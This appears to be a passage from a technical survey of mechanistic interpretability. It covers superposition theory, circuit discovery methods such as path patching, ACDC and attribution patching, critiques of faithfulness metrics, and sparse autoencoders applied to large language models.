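A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at exact right angles. If a small overlap is acceptable, the number grows exponentially with $m$. The overlap between two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of $m$ small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a typical size of $1/\sqrt{m}$. The probability that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ vectors there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so if

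$$N < e^{m\varepsilon^2/4},$$

the expected number of pairs with too much overlap is below one, and some choice of $N$ vectors has none. For 10,000 dimensions and an overlap of at most 0.1, this allows about 70 billion directions.

A network cannot use many features in superposition at once, because the small overlaps among $k$ active features add up to interference of order $\sqrt{k/m}$ in the readout of any other feature. The width required also depends on how the features are read. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A procedure that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the vector can work with a width of about $k\log(n/k)$.

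### Computing with features in superposition

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so the networks had enough neurons to do this for only 20 of the numbers. On dense inputs, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was active on 1 percent of inputs, some neurons were polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent all of them were highly polysemantic. The networks used these polysemantic neurons, which the hypothesis predicts, to compute approximately on many features at once.

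*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network can compute the logical AND of every pair among $n$ on-off features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only if both features are on. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair then estimates their AND. Other features sometimes activate these neurons too, but the errors stay small if few features are active at once.

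If each input feature arrives on its own line, the number of neurons this needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of $n$. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. For deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that reduce the errors that would otherwise build up, and the width grows roughly with $n^{2/3}$. These growth rates apply to very large $n$. Shi and colleagues point out that the construction for separate inputs involves the eighth power of a logarithm, which for a million features is about 25 billion, compared with 500 billion pairs.

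Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute features in superposition. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of $T$ pairwise ANDs when only its weights are changed. There are at least $T!$ such lists, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold about $T \log T$ bits. A fixed number of layers with $m$ neurons each has on the order of $m^2$ weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, $m$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. This means $m$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ features, although they could store exponentially many. They also built a network that comes close to the limit, using about $\sqrt{T}\log T$ neurons when at most two inputs are active.

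This limit does not apply to Hänni and colleagues' network, which computes about $n^2/2$ ANDs with roughly $\sqrt{n}$ neurons, because that network always computes the same complete set of pairs. Adler and Shavit's network must be able to produce any chosen list in any order, and specifying the list takes up most of the weights. It is unclear which task is closer to what a language model does.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculated more exact thresholds for reading pairwise ANDs from random directions, with one readout unit for each pair. When $k$ is very small compared with $n$, the stored vector needs between $2k\log n$ and $16k\log n$ dimensions, depending on how well the readout's bias is set and what counts as success. Requiring the average number of errors to approach zero takes more dimensions than requiring every output to be right with near certainty,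 because the errors come from shared features and a rare bad input can produce many at once, which raises the average.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it does. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

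Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the loss. Under the usual squared error, the network again handled only half the inputs. Under the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more, it handled all 100, though imperfectly. Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was used by 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activation pattern onto another input's neurons, the output moved with it in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that training can produce such a code, but it required an unusual loss function. On the all-pairs AND task, Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found that trained networks used dense circuits, unlike the sparse constructions by Hänni and colleagues and by Adler and Shavit.

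Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Finding such a combination in a trained model therefore does not show that the model uses it.

### From toy models to language models

The argument that language models use superposition runs as follows:

1. They represent features as directions.
2. They have more useful features than dimensions, and most features are rare.
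3. Under these conditions, training produces superposition.
4. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, as observed.

The toy models show only that training produces superposition under the stated conditions, and mostly in networks whose sole task is to rebuild their input. Elhage and colleagues built linear directions and sparsity into the set-up, and made the features independent in most experiments. They supported these assumptions with outside evidence, such as the finding that in older language systems the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Language models can also give facts about people who surely appear less than once in a million tokens, which makes it plausible that many features are rare. However, Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse.

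The comparison with real networks was qualitative. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features should be rarer. The toy models reproduce these patterns. However, polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two neurons each represent one feature and a 45-degree rotation mixes them, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions stay at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

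Later studies tested stricter predictions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from the fact that the squared overlap of random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$. In their toy model with strong superposition, the loss therefore falls in proportion to $1/m$, an exponent of 1. For openly available language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The match is encouraging, but they treated tokens as the features and examined only the matrix that produces the logits, so the result provides little evidence about the layers in between.

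A less successful prediction concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. In the toy models, superposition made networks more than three times as vulnerable to these examples, and training against them reduced superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that in other networks the effect of this training depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. When the task was simple, the training could increase the number of features. The study estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, so its result depends on how well those recover the features.

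Other claims about language models are still extrapolations from toy models. These include the ideas that their features form regular shapes and that they noisily simulate much larger sparse networks, as well as any estimate of how many features they have. Researchers responded by using sparse autoencoders to look for feature directions in real activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard the weights as central to understanding a model beyond single examples, but even a complete list of directions would leave the weights hard to interpret. In the pentagon, every feature has a nonzero connection to every other, although the network's task relates none of them. Someone who read these connections as a circuit would find relationships that exist only because the features share too few dimensions.

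### Features that are not single directions

The assumption that each feature is one direction also has exceptions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle, and the months around another. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither has a meaning alone. They used interventions to argue that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rely on these circles to answer questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They proposed a version of the superposition hypothesis in which the overlapping units can be small multidimensional spaces. Other researchers have reported that models represent numbers as helices and colours in a way that mirrors how people perceive them.

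A model can represent months or days in a circle in its activations without using the circle for calculation. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses decimal addition instead. Correlations in the training data can also produce circular arrangements, which the toy experiments could not have shown because their features were independent.

Engels and colleagues also reported that the circle represents time continuously, because "early" and "late" shift a day towards its neighbours. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate states. When they moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Mentioning a clock time shifted a day by at most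 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

The intervention on time of day is the most convincing part. Moving the activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre along one day's radius, rather than into the gap between the days.

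Gupta and colleagues note that the days of the week may be an especially favourable case for this result because there are only seven of them. They have not yet run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

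## Circuits located by intervening on language models

Researchers can look for circuits in a pretrained language model without knowing its true features. They test which of the model's built-in components, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, matter for one narrow behaviour. The behaviour has to be narrow because nobody can run a language model on every possible input.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known analysis of this kind. It examines how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A model could get it right by finding the names, dropping the repeated one and giving the other.

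### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of them, and the average difference was 3.56. These figures compare only the two names. The mean probability of the right name was 49 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 percent.

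The team also filled the templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". They ablated a head at a given position by replacing its output with its average over these corrupted sentences. This average preserves what the sentences share, such as their grammar and the expectation that a name comes next, but removes information about which names occurred and whether one was repeated. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, because they all repeat one.

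The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of heads | Where they attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From the word after the first "John" to the first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Induction | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Signal the repetition and where the first "John" was |
| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal the repetition and where the first "John" was |
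| S-inhibition | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the logits with a technique they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream. Path patching changes it only for one chosen destination:

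1. Run the model on an original sentence and on its corrupted counterpart, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again, but let the destination receive the head's output from the corrupted run. The change may pass through MLP blocks on the way, but not through other heads.
3. Recompute everything after the destination and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Patching the paths from three heads in layers 9 and 10 to the logits caused a large fall in the logit difference. On average, these heads gave 59 percent of their attention to the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, which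 means they normally push the output away from the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads make the model less confident, so that its mistakes add less to the training loss.

The researchers then patched paths leading to the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads signal which name to avoid ("John") and its position. The position signal, which comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads, matters more. Patching in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88 percent of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position produced less than 8 percent of that drop.

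### Backup heads and the three tests

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads copied the right name to the output instead. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, caused this self-repair, but they did not test the idea. Path patching to the logits avoids self-repair because it prevents other heads from changing their outputs in response.

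They proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in $C$ run normally and all other heads are ablated, and let $M$ be the full model.

**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs like the model. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the original 3.56. Later studies often also subtract the score on corrupted inputs, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) do in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*:

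$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{full model} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

If the full model scores 4.0, the corrupted run scores 0.5 and the circuit alone scores 3.3, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Without subtracting the corrupted run's score, it would be 3.3 / 4.0 = 0.825. Faithfulness can exceed 1, for instance when a circuit omits heads that lower the full model's score.

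**Completeness** asks whether the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two redundant routes to the answer and the circuit includes only one. The circuit is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that route from both, the circuit fails while the model carries on. So for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. With 26 heads there are 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and entire classes of heads, and the differences were small. When they searched for bad cases by adding one part at a time to $K$, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. The circuit is therefore clearly incomplete, and the subsets that expose this mix heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

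**Minimality** requires that every part be needed. For each part $v$, there should be some subset $K$ of the others such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ changes the score noticeably. Every head met this criterion, but for some the change was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness was the easiest test to pass. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model's performance more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1, but random ablations easily showed that it was incomplete.

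### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). It treats attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes of a graph. Every node can affect every later one through the residual stream, which gives GPT-2 small about 32,000 edges.

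ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it replaces the value carried by one incoming edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this moves the output probabilities away from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge. It then tests the next one.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. As a control, Conmy and colleagues also ran their search methods on reset networks. All the methods did much better on trained networks, though two alternatives to ACDC could also fit circuits to reset networks in some settings.

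ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge it tests, which takes a lot of compute in large models. It also tends to miss negative heads. Its results depend on the score, the threshold, the corrupted prompts and, in one case, the order in which it tested the edges.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate for all edges at once, called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimated change in the score is

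$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of $v$. If an activation would change by 3 and the score rises by 0.1 per unit, the estimate is 0.3. All the edges together need two forward passes and one backward pass.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) matched hand-made circuits better on average than automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) did, even though it only roughly approximates the effects of patching. On one task, its estimates were about twice as large as the true effects and explained only 27 percent of their variance. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

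Edge attribution patching (EAP) fails when the score is flat at the normal activation. Suppose the score equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

To fix this, Hanna and colleagues blended the two inputs in several steps and averaged the gradients taken at each step, a method they called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"). If the activation in the example moves evenly with the input, five steps give values of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the estimate is still inaccurate, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. Using five steps takes about five times as much computation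 as EAP.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the essential edge from the embedding to the first MLP block. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

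The study also casts doubt on judging a circuit by its overlap with a known one, because a few shared connections can matter far more than the rest. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country shared 58 percent of their combined nodes. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

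### Scores that depend on the ablation

Faithfulness also has problems as a measure. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in measuring it, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. The seven earlier studies reviewed in the paper all used different combinations.

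Miller and colleagues re-measured the indirect-object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87 percent. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did using activations from individual corrupted sentences instead of averages. Ablating edges instead of nodes, at the positions the circuit specifies, best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed, but it pushed the median score well above 100 percent.

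The share of a model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. The ratio of the averages is 100 percent, but the average of the two ratios, 300 and 60 percent, is 180 percent. Wang and colleagues compared averages, which hides how poorly a circuit can match the model on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for the middle half of prompts could span 50 points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

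Miller and colleagues attribute some of this sensitivity to the ablation partly defining the task. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that still performs the task has to include whatever produces that information. Averaging over corrupted sentences preserves it, and the circuit only has to choose between names. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known in advance. ACDC had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but the reference circuit assumed zero ablation, while ACDC had used corrupted inputs. With matching ablations, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly.

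This explains why studies of different questions disagree, but not why results vary from prompt to prompt within a single test. That variation suggests that the circuit matches the model on average partly because its errors cancel out.

### Patching a single direction

Since a head or MLP block can carry several signals, researchers also patch single directions within its activations. They often find a direction by training, using an algorithm that adjusts it until patching along it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed without revealing how the model normally works.

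Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its input. For input $x$, the hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is zero for every input, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the network is run on 1 and patched from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5, as in the run on 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third unit, because the difference in the first unit between the two runs makes the second unit nonzero.

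Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal about the position of the repeated name and measured how much of the logit difference a patch removed. Patching the entire MLP block in layer 8 raised the difference by 8 percent, while patching one trained direction in the same block removed 46.7 percent. When they took out the part of that direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, the effect shrank to 13.5 percent. Patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 removed 140.7 percent, so on average the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. This effect was almost as large after the same correction.

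Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the correction can also reject good directions. In the three-unit example, the third unit is clearly the right answer, but removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore makes the patch from 5 into 1 give 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the suspicious patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases, a result they would count as finding nothing. They regarded the effects that Makelov and colleagues called illusions as facts about the network's geometry.

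Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a part responsible for half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone, because circuits often combine several such parts. The objection still shows that their correction cannot identify an illusion by itself, but it does not explain the discrepancy within the MLP block. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the entire block has none, either the block contains opposing signals that normally cancel out, or the patch created a route the model does not use. Makelov and colleagues considered exact cancellation implausible because they expected to find such directions in nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts.

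### Whether the same circuit turns up again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and argue that it should be reported with a measure of uncertainty. They repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets, across three tasks and three models, and also varied the wording and corruption of the prompts and the settings of the search algorithm. Small changes produced very different circuits.

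Approximations such as EAP add noise, but patching effects also vary when they are calculated exactly. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge for each prompt on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and found that the effects varied widely. Applying a threshold to the average effect means that a small difference can determine whether an edge is included in the circuit, and a single circuit diagram doesn't show the variation behind that average. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how the model handles each prompt. For instance, Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit was consistently more faithful for one order of the names than for the other.

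A circuit that recurs across a task's examples may not be specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of its examples. With attention heads and MLP blocks as units, this shared circuit covered a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks.

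With individual neurons as units, the pattern reversed. Ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's, but the shared neurons made up a median of only 3.9 percent of each example's circuit. These figures are for EAP-IG. A second method, which replaces gradients with another way of passing importance back through the layers, showed the same general pattern. But the two methods' circuits for the same task, built from heads and MLP blocks, had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of parts in both divided by the number in either). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

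The lack of specificity came largely from MLP blocks, which made up most of the components shared between tasks in the model that Li and Subramani examined closely. Ablating an entire MLP block removes thousands of neurons, many of which may serve unrelated purposes. The finding therefore applies more directly to circuits found by automated methods that include MLP blocks than to the indirect-object circuit, which consists of attention heads. However, the few heads shared across tasks also had general-purpose roles.

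Comparisons between models raise similar problems. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, some with all their weights and some with most weights fixed at zero. They then compared the ten top-ranked attention heads in two models. Many heads had equal scores, so the rule for breaking ties affected which ones made the list. The overlap was high under a fixed rule but fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance.

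Some of Sheng and Fu's claims held up better. Circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components missing from the circuits for the individual rules. In a sparse model, ablating these extra components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but left accuracy on the simple ones largely intact. Sheng and Fu also cite earlier work showing that algorithms and types of components persist through training even when the individual heads involved change. A claim about what a group of components does may therefore be more stable than a list of its members.

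### From a located circuit to an explained one

An intervention shows how much changing a particular part of a model, in a particular way and on particular prompts, changes the output. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not identify what information the part carried or how the part computed it. Conmy and colleagues state that ACDC automates only the search for connections, which leaves researchers to work out what each part does.

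For the indirect-object circuit, much of the evidence about the heads' roles came from other experiments, such as the copying test and the sentences that separated names from positions. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads, which normally help to predict a repeated word, come to signal a position in this circuit. They also didn't explain the MLP blocks, which they left running throughout. The model could still do the task with almost any one of these blocks ablated, but it failed when the researchers ablated every block after the first.

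An explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should lead to more wrong choices. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. Repeating "John" once more instead lowered it to 0.4 percent. These results support the general account, although the researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The model still chose correctly in most cases, and they could not fully explain why.

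Miller and colleagues describe causal scrubbing, which tests the claimed roles more directly. If someone claims that a part only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on any other should leave the output unchanged. In its full form, the method treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impractical.

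This kind of analysis also requires a hypothesis about what each part represents. Wang and colleagues could separate the two signals from the S-inhibition heads because they had guessed what the signals were and could write sentences that changed one without the other. Researchers have no such guesses for most heads and MLP blocks in a large model.

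## Features learned from the activations of large models

According to the superposition hypothesis, each activation is the sum of a few directions from a large set. If this is right, an algorithm might recover those directions from the activations alone, and researchers would not have to guess in advance what the model represents. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

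An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives that feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, so only a few directions contribute to the result.

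Suppose a model's activations have only four entries, and the activation at the end of a sentence about driving over the Golden Gate Bridge is (3, 5, 2, 2). Before $\sigma$ is applied, the encoder gives 5 for a unit labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", 2 for "tourist attractions", 1 for "transit infrastructure", 0.3 for "brain sciences" and negative numbers for everything else. The numbers are invented, but all four labels come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. If $\sigma$ removes the 0.3 as well as the negative numbers, the decoder adds up three directions:

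| Learned feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Tourist attractions | 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| Transit infrastructure | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | | | (3, 5.2, 2.2, 0.8) |

The sum is close to the original except in the last entry, and the squared error is 1.52.

The early SAEs used a ReLU for $\sigma$ and minimised

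$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The second term penalises the total strength of the units, which pushes most strengths to zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the example has a loss of 1.52 + 0.8 = 2.32. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

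The penalty also causes shrinkage. If a unit's correct strength is $a$ and no other unit overlaps with it, the value of $z$ that minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$. The SAE therefore understates the strength even of features that are plainly present.

Newer designs avoid this by separating which units are active from how strongly they fire. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. With $k=3$, it would drop "brain sciences" from the example. JumpReLU gives each unit its own learned threshold and sets the unit to zero below it. Its penalty applies to the number of active units rather than their total strength. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active units across a batch, so a complicated token can have more of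 them than a simple one.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose sparse autoencoders (SAEs) over more powerful algorithms for finding sparse combinations of features, partly because a stronger method might recover information that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles the first half of an MLP block, so the model could plausibly extract anything the SAE can.

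Unlike circuit analysis, an SAE does not explain how the network computes. On the indirect-object task, it might find a unit that fires when a name has occurred twice. That would show that the information is present, but not which heads produced it or whether later layers use it. A variant called a transcoder imitates an MLP block's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. An SAE performs only the decomposition. However, because standard SAE training does not use a unit's effects on the model's output, researchers can use those effects to check independently what the unit means.

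### From 512 neurons to 34 million learned features

Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer that had 512 MLP neurons. One neuron fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes an earlier attempt to prevent polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, by training networks in which very few neurons fire at once. Neurons stayed polysemantic even without superposition. The paper explains this with a network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features. Only one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features,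 the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because it gives the lower loss.

The team instead trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. Most of their detailed analysis covers the dictionary with 4,096 units. They argued that a typical unit was interpretable, and that several had specific causal roles in the model and matched no single neuron.

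Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAEs would work on a model in public use. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On an average token, fewer than 300 units were active, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many units responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images, even though the SAEs were trained only on activations from text.

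A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues reported training an SAE with 16 million units on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They found that reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries grew, and that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Their training passages were only 64 tokens long, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

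Later large open releases have far smaller dictionaries but cover more models and layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. It includes separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with up to 262,000 units at every layer and about a million at four layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers all layers of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters, and its widest dictionaries have about 131,000 units. The largest model studied among these releases is the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, for which the company Goodfire published two SAEs in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

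Storing activations takes a large part of the resources needed to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that SAEs trained repeatedly on a limited store of activations do about as well as those trained only on new ones, if the store is varied enough.

### Automated descriptions

Millions of units are too many to label by hand, so researchers collect passages on which a unit fires, use a language model to describe what the passages have in common, and score the description.

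A good description of a unit has high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of the unit's firings that the description covers, and precision is the share of matching text on which the unit fires. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". If a sample contains the word "stop" 1,000 times, 100 of them in these phrases, the description "the word stop" has a recall of 100 percent but a precision of only 10 percent. An earlier scoring method, which mostly rewarded recall, rated this description highly. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their units become more specific.

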